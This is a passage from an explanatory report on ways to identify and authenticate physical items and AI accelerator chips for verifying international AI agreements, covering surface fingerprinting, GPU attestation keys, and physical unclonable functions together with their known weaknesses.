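Laser scanning has had longer trials in working conditions. European Commission researchers built a system that identifies the steel cylinders used to carry uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that enrichment plants process. A laser measures the three-dimensional shape of the cylinder's front surface, and a computer compares it with earlier scans. Inspectors can carry a portable unit, and a fixed unit records cylinders entering and leaving a process area without an operator. The researchers evaluated the system on several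 years of data, including a year of field tests.

A related system identifies containers by the shape of their welds. In tests on hundreds of welds, it made no false matches or false rejections. This is a much better test than one on five bombs, but it does not rule out a modest error rate. A system that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine welds would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 300 trials.

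*Coherent scanning interferometry for copper canister authentication and applied forensics* proposes using marks inside engraved serial numbers as fingerprints for the copper canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel. Anyone can engrave the same number on another canister, but the cutting tool leaves tiny random scratches at the bottom of each character. The study investigates whether these scratches can be used to tell canisters apart when measured with an optical instrument that detects height differences of less than a millionth of a millimetre.

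### Paper, plastic cards and glass beads

Some of the best statistics come from paper, which is cheap to test. A laser shining on a rough surface produces a grainy pattern called speckle, because the reflected waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. In *Forgery* (2005), James Buchanan and colleagues at Imperial College London found that this pattern could identify almost any paper document, plastic card or product package.

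Their scanner measured the reflected light at four angles as the laser moved across the surface. As Weiss explained in Science News, it recorded a 1 where the light was brighter than average and a 0 where it was dimmer. Sheets of paper remained recognisable after the team crumpled, soaked and baked them. Scientific American's *Paper's Natural 'Fingerprint' Could Be Built-In Passport Protection* reports the team's estimate that the probability of two sheets having indistinguishable fingerprints was below 10<sup>−72</sup>. For smoother plastic cards, the figure was 10<sup>−20</sup>. Some of the researchers had financial ties to a company already making the scanner.

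An ordinary office scanner can also fingerprint paper. Clarkson, Weyrich and colleagues (2009), in *Fingerprinting Blank Paper Using Commodity Scanners*, scanned each sheet four times, turning it by 90 degrees between scans. A tiny slope in the paper looks brighter when it faces the lamp and darker when it faces away, so subtracting scans taken in opposite orientations reveals the slope. The software measured 100 small patches this way and turned each into 32 bits, giving 3,200 bits per sheet.

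Clarkson and colleagues took five readings of each of five sheets. Readings of the same sheet differed in 99 bits on average and at most 177, while readings of different sheets differed in 1,600 on average and at least 1,490. Scribbling on the paper raised the average difference for the same sheet to 286 bits, printing over it to 562 and soaking it to 570, all still well below the smallest difference between different sheets.

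The researchers fitted curves to the results for clean paper and used them to calculate that the chance of an error in a single comparison was 1 in 10<sup>148</sup>. They had made 12,000 comparisons, but many used different patches of the same few sheets, and five sheets form only ten different pairs. The gap between right and wrong matches is convincing, but ten pairs are too few to show that the curves remain accurate for events that rare.

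In 2002, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the random arrangement of glass beads inside a small block of clear epoxy as a fingerprint, instead of a surface. They shone a laser through the block and converted the speckle into 2,400 bits. Changing the laser's angle gave a new set of bits, so an inspector could use the angle as a challenge and the speckle as the response. The team tested four blocks at 144 angles each. Repeat readings differed in a quarter of their bits on average, compared with half for unrelated readings. Drilling a hole about half a millimetre wide changed 46 per cent of the bits.

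These blocks are hard to copy, but an inspector would still have to attach one to the item, so they don't solve the transfer problem. They mainly influenced chip designers, who later looked for electrical versions of the same effect.

### How often items match by chance

A false acceptance occurs when the wrong item passes a check, and a false rejection occurs when the right one fails. The designer balances the two by choosing how much difference to allow between the recorded fingerprint and a later reading.

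Suppose a reading device turns each item into 256 bits, each as random as a coin toss. Two different items will differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation across pairs of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8 bits.

Repeat readings of the same item also differ slightly because of dust, electrical noise and small positioning errors. If each bit has a 10 per cent chance of changing, two 256-bit readings differ in about 26 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.8 bits.

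The designer might accept any item that differs from its record in 77 bits or fewer. That threshold is 51 bits, or 6.4 standard deviations, below the average for a wrong item, so the false acceptance rate is about 1 in 13 billion by the exact formula for coin tosses. It is also more than ten standard deviations above the average for the right item, so a false rejection would practically never happen.

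Real readers don't perform that well, because bit errors tend to occur together. When the MIT team moved the laser by 0.06 millimetres, the reading became unrelated to the original. A calculation that treats bit errors as independent misses this kind of failure, so designers have to measure false rejections in realistic trials.

The bits of a fingerprint may also be partly redundant. If neighbouring bits tend to agree, the fraction of bits that differ between two items varies more from pair to pair than it would if the bits were independent. The number of independent bits is roughly 0.25 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of that fraction. For the MIT blocks the variance was 0.00107, so the 2,400 bits were equivalent to only about 233 independent ones. By the same calculation, the 3,200 bits in Clarkson and colleagues' paper were equivalent to about 2,300.

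### Searching a whole registry

An inspector usually knows which item they are supposed to be examining, perhaps from its serial number, and compares the reading with that item's record. This is one-to-one matching. If the label is missing, the inspector can search the whole registry for a match, which is one-to-many matching. An item that isn't in the registry could then match any of the records by chance. As long as the overall risk of a false match is small, it is roughly the false acceptance rate multiplied by the number of records.

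The table applies this to the 256-bit example.

| Bits allowed to differ | Chance that a wrong item matches one given record | Chance that it matches any of 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 in 850,000 | 1 in 9 |
| 77 | 1 in 13 billion | 1 in 130,000 |
| 70 | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 80 million |

A threshold of 90 might be good enough for checking one item against its own record, but it would be a poor choice for searching the registry.

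Looking for duplicates is harder still. To find out whether an owner has enrolled the same chip twice under different serial numbers, the registry's keepers have to compare every record with every other, which for 100,000 chips means about five billion pairs. With a threshold of 77, the chance that at least one pair of different chips will look like a duplicate is about one in three. A threshold of 70 cuts that to less than one in a thousand, and in this idealised example the right chip would still almost never be rejected.

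### A forger does not rely on chance

The chance-match rate of one in ten billion applies when the wrong item is another one from the production line. It does not measure resistance to a forger, who starts with the genuine fingerprint and tries to reproduce it. If the forger gets four-fifths of the 256 bits right, the copy will differ from the record in about 67 bits, including reading errors, and will pass more than nine times out of ten.

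Palm and DeVolpi's experiments show how large the difference can be. They deliberately copied a scratched metal disc and compared the copies with the original, using a correlation score of 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated surfaces. Seven comparisons at a magnification of 5,500 scored between 0.61 and 0.92. Two pairs of casts from the genuine surface, photographed at a magnification of 4,000, scored 0.91 and 0.92.

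Correlation alone was therefore a weak defence. The copies had small defects along their brightest ridges, so Palm and DeVolpi added a test that focused on those areas. With both tests, six of the seven comparisons with copies failed. But they had chosen the pass marks after examining these images, so the result doesn't show how well the tests would detect new copies. At a magnification of only 700, two further comparisons with copies scored almost the same as genuine casts.

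A Los Alamos team then spent several years attacking the tag and made epoxy copies of aluminium surfaces. Palm and De Volpi objected that this was not a complete forgery, because an inspector would notice epoxy in place of metal. The objection is reasonable, but it means the tag's security depends partly on the inspector seeing the difference.

The two laboratories also disagreed about reliability. Los Alamos found that successive casts matched less and less well, and predicted that the correlation would settle at 0.74, only slightly above Argonne's pass mark of 0.7. Palm and De Volpi blamed the way Los Alamos made its casts, and found that its software lowered the scores. They proposed settling the matter with a realistic contest. Argonne would enrol some surfaces and return them to the attackers, who would later present a mixture of originals and copies for Argonne to tell apart.

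Clarkson and colleagues' system for fingerprinting paper stores a hash of the fingerprint with extra data for correcting reading errors, so stealing the stored record doesn't reveal the surface. This offers little protection against an owner who has the original. Clarkson and colleagues left open whether such an owner could forge a sheet after learning which patches the reader would check. An owner of AI chips would have the original for years, so inspectors should keep the choice of patches secret until they arrive, which would force a forger to reproduce the whole surface.

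### What could serve on a GPU

The tests described above used bombs, containers, metal samples, plastic cards and paper, so they provide little evidence about how a fingerprint would survive on a working GPU. Another difficulty is that the easiest surfaces to reach in a server belong to the least important parts.

An inspector could scan scratches or welds on a server's case without switching the server off, but the owner can move the boards to another case. The circuit board is better to fingerprint. It is usually made of fibreglass and epoxy, one of the materials on which BDM tried the ultrasonic tag. Hill and colleagues report that the tag was most sensitive to positioning on this material, and the tests did not establish whether the signature would stay the same over long periods or in different conditions. Solder joints also vary from board to board, and an inspector could photograph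 them, but repairs would change them, and a workshop can move a processor to a different board.

The best place for a fingerprint is the processor's package. The back of the silicon is fairly smooth, but the text etched on it might contain random detail, as the engraved numbers on the copper canisters do. A technician would have to remove the cooler and clean off the thermal paste to read it, which might scratch the surface. Ultrasound might pick up irregularities in the solder and filler beneath the silicon, though years of heating and cooling could alter them.

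The owner would also have to accept the method. Few data-centre operators would welcome acetone or ultrasonic gel on an expensive board. Palm and De Volpi warn that acetone may dissolve some fibreglass surfaces, and suggest a water-soluble plastic for those. A laser or camera would be easier to accept, unless the owner regarded close-up images of the package as a trade secret.

Before choosing any of these features, an inspectorate would need a trial on the actual hardware. It could enrol several hundred GPUs, run them at full load for a year, and then have different operators read them again with different instruments. Some of the boards should go through ordinary repairs during that year. An independent laboratory should also try to copy a few of the GPUs, under the rules of the contest that Palm and De Volpi proposed.

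## Identity keys and certificates in AI accelerators

A secret key inside the chip avoids most of these practical problems. An inspector's computer can query a GPU through its server, so nobody has to remove a cooler or spread gel on a circuit board. However, the GPU must be switched on and working.

Software can also read a GPU's serial number. Unlike a label, that number can't be peeled off, but a decoy can repeat it with a small program. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that Nvidia also builds a per-device identifier into every GPU, which customers can use to look up the GPU's certificate. An inspector can use it to find the right record too, but a decoy can repeat this identifier as easily as the serial number.

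A device identity key avoids this weakness by signing a fresh challenge each time. Nvidia's software uses random challenges at least 128 bits long, which gives at least 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities. If a decoy held recordings of a billion genuine answers, the chance that one of them matched the next challenge would be about 3 in 10<sup>30</sup>. A decoy therefore needs access to the key to answer reliably.

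### How a GPU answers a challenge

Nvidia built this check for confidential computing, a set of features that lets customers process private data on a rented machine without trusting the machine's owner. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how it works on the H100 from Nvidia's documents, its patents and experiments with its software. The check goes like this:

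1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into the GPU's fuses, tiny links that can change state only once. It keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key.
2. Nvidia signs a certificate for the public key, which identifies the chip as a genuine Nvidia GPU.
3. Later, somebody who wants to check the GPU uses a program called a verifier to send it a random number.
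4. The GPU returns a signed report containing this number and 64 measurements, which are hashes of its firmware (its built-in software) and its settings.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, checks the signature on the report and compares the measurements with the expected values.

The chain has five certificates, with Nvidia's root certificate at the top. Below it are certificates for the GPU model, for the authority that provisions the chips, for the individual GPU and for the key that signs the report. Each key signs the certificate below it. The GPU supplies the bottom two certificates, and the driver (the server software that operates the GPU) supplies the rest.

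An owner who tampered with the driver could make it supply a false root certificate with a consistent false chain beneath it. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

A manufacturer can revoke a certificate if, for example, it learns that the key has leaked. The verifier normally checks each certificate with Nvidia's online service. At a site without an internet connection, an inspector can run the whole check locally, but Nertney warns that the revocation data may then be out of date.

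At each full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key and uses its permanent key to sign a certificate for it. The GPU then signs the report with the attestation key, which limits how often it has to use the permanent key.

The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but Gu and colleagues point out that signed firmware can still have flaws. The measurements show whether the GPU is running an old version with known weaknesses. To check them, the verifier needs a list of correct values, which Nvidia publishes and signs.

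A genuine GPU can fail this part of the check. When some of its memory is faulty, Nvidia can permanently disable the affected section by burning more fuses. This changes the measurements, and Nvidia warns that some older drivers then reject the repaired GPU. An inspector who looked only at the overall result might accuse an honest owner of substitution.

Nvidia's software reports each check separately. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a warning for a certificate that is on hold. An inspector who wants to identify a chip should look first at the certificates and the signature. If those are valid but a measurement is wrong, the problem is more likely to be the GPU's condition than its identity.

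### What the standards settle

Nvidia and other manufacturers base these checks on shared standards. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, covers how a chip turns one permanent secret into a series of keys. When the chip starts, it combines the secret with a hash of the first firmware it is about to run, and passes on only the result:

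next secret = *F*(current secret, hash of next firmware)

Here *F* is a one-way function, so the firmware can't recover the permanent secret from its output. Each piece of firmware repeats the calculation for the next. Two chips running the same firmware have different keys because they started with different secrets. If somebody alters the firmware on one chip, that chip's later keys change too, so it can no longer sign with the old ones.

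In the ConnectX-9, an Nvidia network card, one certificate contains a hash of the hardware settings and the first firmware, and the next contains a hash of the main firmware. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the card recreates these certificates each time it starts and keeps them in temporary memory.

DICE leaves manufacturers many choices. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies some of them, including the cryptographic methods, the length of the permanent secret and how the secret gets into the chip.

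The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines standard commands that a verifier can use to request a certificate, send a challenge or ask for measurements, so an inspector doesn't need a different protocol for each manufacturer's chips. Nvidia uses SPDM in its GPUs and network equipment.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published an architecture for remote attestation in 2023. It distinguishes the device that provides evidence (the attester) from the organisation that checks it (the verifier) and the one that acts on the result (the relying party). In an inspection, the GPU would be the attester and the inspectorate would be the relying party.

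The inspectorate still has to choose a verifier. Nvidia offers a verification service, and Intel (2026) offers one that can check an H100 or B200 GPU together with the server's main processor. The inspectorate could also run the verifier itself to avoid relying on a company's verdict, but it would still need Nvidia's root certificate and list of correct measurements. In an agreement between the United States and China, China might object to relying that much on an American company.

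None of these standards guarantees that a key is hard to extract. Chips that follow all of them can still differ greatly in how well they protect their secrets, because that depends on how each manufacturer designs and builds its hardware.

### Which Nvidia parts have their own identity

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes an identical process for the next generation, Blackwell. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Rubin GPUs also support attestation. Nvidia's descriptions don't show that the A100 and other GPUs from before Hopper support the same kind of attestation, so a regulator would have to check those models separately.

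Each GPU has its own key, so a server with eight GPUs should give eight valid answers under eight different certificates. A server that gives only one could contain a single real GPU and seven dummies.

Other parts of an AI system have identities too. According to Nvidia, the identity key in its network switches may be in the main chip, a separate security chip or a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard type of security chip. An inspector needs to know which one holds the key, because repairs affect each differently.

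| Where the key is | What it identifies | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses in the GPU's silicon | That piece of silicon | It moves with the processor to a new board or server |
| A separate security chip on a circuit board | The board that carries the chip | A replacement board has a new identity |
| A TPM in a switch tray | The tray, as long as the TPM stays in it | A replacement TPM changes the tray's identity |

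The GPU's own key is the best choice for tracking a GPU, because a key elsewhere on the board could still pass authentication checks after somebody had replaced the GPU.

### Off unless somebody turns it on

Nertney describes the H100 with confidential computing switched off as "Standard H100 operation". The key is in the fuses whether confidential computing is on or off, but Nvidia documents attestation as part of that mode, so an inspector should plan to have it switched on.

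This requires a server whose main processor supports confidential computing, with suitable firmware and software. The operator then has to reset the GPU, which wipes its memory and interrupts any running work. An agreement would have to oblige owners to buy compatible servers and accept the interruption, or else to leave the mode on permanently.

The hardware support extends to GPUs that Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the firmware needed for confidential computing on the H20 and H800, weaker versions of Hopper that Nvidia made to comply with earlier American export rules.

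Even customers who use confidential computing may not check their GPUs often. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event when a program starts. An inspector should therefore send a new challenge during the visit.

### Caliptra, AMD and Google

Caliptra is a small security block that manufacturers can build into their own chips. Anyone can read its circuit design and firmware, whereas outsiders can't examine most of the firmware inside an Nvidia GPU. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project in 2022, and CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, now maintains it.

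CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies how the block creates an identity. The fuses hold an encrypted secret. When the chip starts from cold, dedicated hardware decrypts the secret, derives the identity key from it and immediately clears the decrypted secret, so software never has access to it. Either the chip or the manufacturer can generate the secret. The first option is generally safer, because a secret supplied by the manufacturer exists outside the chip first, and somebody could steal it or put it in two chips.

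Caliptra also lets the owner add to the chip's identity. The chip has two fuse slots, each of which can hold a 16-byte random value. When the owner fills a slot and restarts the chip, the chip derives a new key from the factory secret and the added value. Someone who stole the factory secret while the chip was in transit to the owner can't calculate the new key.

An inspectorate could use the same feature by having a chip fill a slot in front of an inspector, then recording the new public key. This would protect only against earlier theft of the factory secret, because an owner who later extracted both that secret and the added value could reproduce the key. The owner could also change the key again by filling the other slot, so inspectors would also need to record the permanent factory identity.

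CHIPS Alliance intends the Caliptra design for data-centre processors, GPUs and network cards, but its specification doesn't list the products that contain it. AMD's and Google's support for Caliptra therefore doesn't prove that a particular AMD accelerator or Google tensor processing unit (TPU) has a Caliptra identity. A regulator would need each company to confirm, for each model, where the key is and whether an outsider can challenge it.

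A key elsewhere in the server is no substitute for one in the accelerator itself. AMD's best-known attestation feature, SEV-SNP, is in its server processors, and a valid response from a processor doesn't identify the accelerators next to it. Google has long fitted its machines with Titan, a separate security chip it designed, which has the same limitation. So far this has mattered less for TPUs than for GPUs because Google keeps most TPUs in its own data centres, but it will matter more if Google places many of its TPUs in other companies' buildings.

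### What a valid answer proves

A valid answer proves only that something with access to the key replied to this challenge. Relay attacks and theft of the manufacturer's signing keys remain possible.

Even if the inspector rules out both of these problems, an attacker may have extracted the key from the chip. A cheap computer holding the key could then sign as the GPU, with a genuine certificate and a correct signature. Several computers could use the same key at once, which would bring back the problem of duplicate numbers on tanks.

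Nvidia doesn't promise to stop every attacker from doing this. Nertney lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as outside the scope of the H100's protection, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) keeps the same exclusion. The protection covers "basic" physical attacks, such as attaching a device that listens to data passing between the GPU and the rest of the server. Gu and colleagues write that the security model excludes attacks that involve opening the GPU's package because it treats them as highly impractical.

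Caliptra has a similar limit, as CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that require removing the chip's lid. It considers attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb the chip with heat or electrical signals, but leaves physical countermeasures to the company that builds the chip.

These limits are reasonable for confidential computing. A dishonest cloud company that wanted one customer's data would take a large risk by dismantling GPUs. A government trying to evade a treaty has much more to gain. It may own thousands of identical GPUs and have years to study them, and could sacrifice dozens to develop a method that works on the rest.

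Researchers with physical access to server processors have obtained the processors' secret attestation keys. Intel and AMD replied that they had not promised protection against such physical attacks. Worried customers must therefore rely largely on controlling who can reach the machines. That is sensible for a company renting space in a well-guarded data centre, but it doesn't help an inspector who suspects the data centre's owner of being the attacker.

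These results show that a manufacturer's certificate is not enough to establish that a key has stayed secret, although they don't show that anyone can extract the fused key from an H100.

Revoking certificates is a partial remedy for key extraction. If a manufacturer learns that somebody has extracted a chip's key, it can revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers will stop accepting it. But an attacker who wants to use the key in a decoy will keep the theft secret. If the manufacturer discovers a weakness that affects every chip of one model, revoking all their certificates would also invalidate the identities of chips that belong to honest owners. New firmware can fix some weaknesses, but not those in the hardware.

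An inspectorate can also make extraction harder to hide. Seals and cameras could show whether anyone had removed a GPU or spent a long time working on it.

### What extraction would cost a smuggler

Every GPU has a different key, so an attacker who wants to hide the removal of 1,000 GPUs has to extract 1,000 keys. The attacker also has to keep the GPUs working in order to use or sell them, so a laboratory method that destroys the chip is of little use.

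Even a key-extraction method that destroys the GPU could help an owner who wants to run more GPUs than an agreement allows. The owner could take keys from GPUs that had already failed and use them to disguise illegal GPUs as the registered originals. This is another reason for inspectors to account for failed chips.

For a gang like the one in the Super Micro case, extracting keys would be much harder than moving labels, because it would need specialist equipment and staff, and a method reliable enough not to ruin expensive stock. A relay attack or bribing an inspector would probably be cheaper. A government has fewer such constraints, so the security of the keys matters much more under a treaty than in ordinary export enforcement.

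### Whether the keys are ready for a treaty

Published assessments of these technologies appear to disagree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates the feasibility of verifying chip identity as "High" and estimates that designing and implementing it would take one to three years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), concludes that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips "appear unlikely to be robust".

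The gap is smaller than it looks. A "High" rating means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments, and manufacturers may have to design new ones. They rate secure cryptography on the chip, which an identity key needs, only "Medium".

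Baker and colleagues are also assessing whether chips can do what they want for a more ambitious use, producing trustworthy records of which AI models the chips have trained or run. This depends on much more of the chip's hardware and software than an identity check, which mainly needs one key to stay secret. Some of their objections therefore matter less here, but an attacker could still extract the key.

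Baker and colleagues base their case partly on past failures. They describe how a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. That figure is hard to interpret, because companies that search harder find more flaws. They acknowledge that some products, such as the iPhone, have improved.

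Scher and Thiergart also criticise how companies test their chips. The hardware security academics they interviewed said that manufacturers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no reward programme for people who report flaws, and companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, a third of what a single AI server can cost. The attackers Scher and Thiergart consider are governments that might spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement, so the absence of a public attack is weak evidence that the keys are safe.

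Baker and colleagues make a less convincing criticism, that Nvidia's GPUs lack a region devoted entirely to security, which would be simpler to protect. Gu and colleagues describe a small processor called SEC2 that Nvidia designed specifically for confidential computing, and report, based on Nvidia's patents, that only SEC2 can read the identity key. But they also found an Nvidia presentation that assigns the signing of reports to a different processor. Outside experts can't easily judge how well Nvidia has protected the signing if they can't tell from public documents which part of the GPU does it.

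Baker and colleagues accept that existing chips may prove secure enough. But a mistake would be expensive to correct, since nobody can redesign a chip's hardware after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cheaper alternative for existing GPUs. Engineers would put the GPU and a small, separate security processor inside an enclosure that disables the GPU if anyone tampers with it. The security processor could be much simpler than a GPU, and each side could examine its design. They estimate it would take one to two years to develop the system and about another year to manufacture and fit the parts. The new key would identify the security processor rather than the GPU, so the enclosure would have to keep the two together.

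## Identifying chips by manufacturing variation

A key burnt into a GPU's fuses remains there when the power is off, so an attacker with a laboratory can take their time searching for it. To avoid storing a key, engineers can have the chip derive one each time it starts from tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. Engineers call a circuit or object that responds according to such random variation a physical unclonable function (PUF). *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (Garcia-Bosque, Díez-Señorans and Sánchez-Azqueta, 2024) traces the concept to definitions from 2001 and 2002. The earlier one came from Pappu, one of the MIT researchers who shone a laser through blocks of glass beads.

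### How identical designs come to differ

A factory makes every chip of a model from the same set of patterns, but it can't control the material atom by atom. As a result, transistors differ slightly in the voltage at which they switch on and in how fast they pass signals. Designers leave enough margin for the chip to compute correctly despite these differences, but a physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit designed so that its output depends on them.

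One source is static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside most processors. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input. Each inverter holds the other in its current state. Designers make the two as alike as possible for performance, according to *Public-Key Based Authentication Architecture for IoT Devices Using PUF* (2020), but small mismatches remain. When the power comes on, the mismatch tips the cell towards 1 or 0. Most cells start with the same value nearly every time, and the pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip. Someone who steals the design files can't work out the pattern, because the mismatches don't appear in the layout.

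In *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable the pattern is on 28 circuit boards, 14 for each of two closely related processors. They averaged 50 readings of each board at 25°C to get a reference. Single readings at that temperature differed from the reference in about 4 per cent of their bits. At 50°C the figure rose to 5.4 per cent for one model and 7.7 per cent for the other, and the worst reading differed by 11.4 per cent. Cooling the boards to 10°C also made the match worse. The match depends on the gap between the temperature at enrollment and the temperature at the later reading, so a GPU that restarts while still hot from work could be harder to identify than any of these boards.

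SRAM shows its start-up pattern only after losing power completely. An ordinary restart often leaves the old contents in place. The chip also has to overwrite the pattern after using it, or other software could read and copy it.

Other PUFs measure delay. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arbiter PUF, in which two signals enter a chain of stages at the same time. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals continue straight or swap paths. At the end, a circuit called the arbiter outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which signal arrives first. Each challenge sends the signals along a different route. With one bit per stage, a chain of 64 stages accepts 2<sup>64</sup> challenges, or about 18 billion billion.

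### One key or many answers

An SRAM PUF in effect has a single response, its start-up pattern, which a chip uses to produce one key. An arbiter PUF can respond to a vast number of challenges. Engineers call the first type a "weak" PUF and the second a "strong" PUF. The names are misleading because they refer to the number of responses, not to how easy the PUF is to break.

A chip with an SRAM PUF can derive a device identity key from its memory's power-up pattern, and the manufacturer can certify the matching public key. An inspector then checks the key in the same way as one stored in fuses, and a relay attack works equally well against either check.

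With a strong PUF, the manufacturer or inspectorate records a list of challenges and responses at enrollment. The inspector later sends the chip one challenge from the list, compares the answer with the recorded response, and never uses that challenge again. The chip needs no cryptography, but the list has to stay secret because anyone with a copy could answer every challenge on it. A registry of public keys does not carry this risk. Under a treaty, anyone who holds the list, including a corrupt inspectorate official, could help a decoy pass.

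### Turning noisy bits into a stable key

A reading with 96 per cent of its bits correct can identify a chip, but it cannot serve as a key, because a single wrong bit makes every signature fail. The chip therefore stores extra information, called helper data, that lets it correct the errors. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The table shows this method for a two-bit key, 1 and 0, using the simplest possible code, which repeats each key bit three times.

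| Step | First key bit | Second key bit |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up bits at enrollment | 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| Key bit, repeated | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |
| Helper data: 1 where the two rows above differ | 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Start-up bits a year later, with one error | 0 **0** 1 | 1 0 1 |
| The later bits, flipped wherever the helper data has a 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| Majority in each group | 1 | 0 |

The chip keeps the helper data in ordinary memory and discards the key and the start-up bits. Anyone who reads the helper data "1 0 0" learns that the first cell disagreed with the key bit and the other two agreed. That doesn't reveal the key bit, as long as each cell was equally likely to start as 1 or 0. If the cells tend towards one value, the helper data reveals some of the key.

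Three repeats are too few in practice. If 4 per cent of bits are wrong and the errors are independent, about one group in 210 has two or more errors, and a 128-bit key comes out wrong nearly half the time. Pham and colleagues cite a better code that produces a 128-bit key from 1,024 cells and fails at most once in a billion attempts, even with 15 per cent of the bits wrong. Their own design, for small sensors without batteries, avoids most errors by switching the chip on and off up to 300 times and picking the 128 most reliable cells from a block of 1,216. It then needs a code that corrects only one error.

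### How unclonable a PUF is

The term "unclonable" is accurate in that even the manufacturer can't deliberately make the same chip twice, but it is misleading about what an attacker can do.

An attacker doesn't have to build a second arbiter PUF if a computer can predict its answers. Fei and colleagues give the response as the sign of a sum:

response = sign(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>64</sub>*x*<sub>64</sub>)

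Each *w* is the small time difference that one stage adds, and each *x* is +1 or −1, depending on the challenge. There are billions of billions of possible challenges, but the chip has only 64 unknown time differences. Machine-learning models can estimate these differences from a modest number of observed answers and then predict the remaining answers. Karimian (2026) makes the general point in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* that a large set of challenges doesn't guarantee unpredictable answers.

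Designers responded by making the circuit more complicated. Some run several chains at once and combine their outputs, while others let the result partway along a chain change what happens later in it. These changes have often protected a design for only a few years. The Interpose PUF appeared in 2018, and researchers could predict its outputs by 2020. Another design appeared in 2020 and lasted until 2024. PUFs often pass standard randomness tests shortly before somebody learns to predict them, so those tests are weak evidence of security.

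Fei and colleagues want to replace this cycle with a calculation of how well an attacker could predict new answers after seeing a given number of old ones, whatever learning method the attacker used. That would be a much better basis for a treaty than a record of failed attacks.

An SRAM PUF gives a model little to learn from, because the chip never reveals its pattern. But researchers have physically cloned one, in work that *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) cites. The key also has to exist in the chip while the chip is using it, and Karimian lists leaks from running circuits among the problems PUF designers still face. An SRAM PUF therefore protects a key best when the chip is off.

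### Fingerprinting ordinary GPUs

Software can measure variation in a GPU's existing circuits, whereas a PUF circuit has to be built in during manufacture. The research began as a warning about privacy, because a website could use these measurements to recognise visitors who had deleted their cookies.

In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), Laor, Mehanna and colleagues describe a web page that makes the GPU draw a few points. It gives one of the GPU's many cores a slow calculation, times the whole drawing, and repeats this with other cores. The list of times is the fingerprint. They tested 88 devices in nine groups of nominally identical hardware, and the results varied widely. Among ten desktop computers with the same Nvidia graphics card, the best version of the method identified the right machine 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Among 23 computers with an older Intel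 processor, its accuracy was 63.7 per cent.

The researchers also swapped the hard drives of two computers, which made no difference. When they swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, the fingerprints moved with them. This is good evidence that the method measured the silicon rather than the rest of the machine. In a separate test over 24 days, accuracy in the Chrome browser declined slightly but stayed above chance.

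Later methods avoid drawing anything by having parallel programs compete for a shared resource and recording which gets it first. Laor and Oren, in *LockedApart*, found this up to 310 times faster than DrawnApart, though they tested it on only six computers and four phones. Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, used a race to a shared counter and picked the right device out of 500 with 70 per cent accuracy. They collected more than 2 million fingerprints and found that accuracy held up under various conditions. That accuracy is valuable to an advertiser, but an inspector who relied on it would challenge three in every ten honest owners.

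Some GPU fingerprints identify only the model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses the small rounding differences that each type of GPU produces in long calculations. A check like this could expose a cheap GPU on a board that looks genuine, but it couldn't distinguish one H100 from another.

### The test on 24 H200s

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) adapted the counter race to the GPUs that AI companies use. They worried that an owner could extract a GPU's identity key, put it in a decoy that answers challenges, and move the real GPU elsewhere. They proposed recording each GPU's fingerprints before sale and having a trusted server request them again later.

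To stop the owner from replaying an old answer, Tee and Happel vary the test each time with a seed, a number from which the GPU calculates a long series of apparently random choices. The test works like this:

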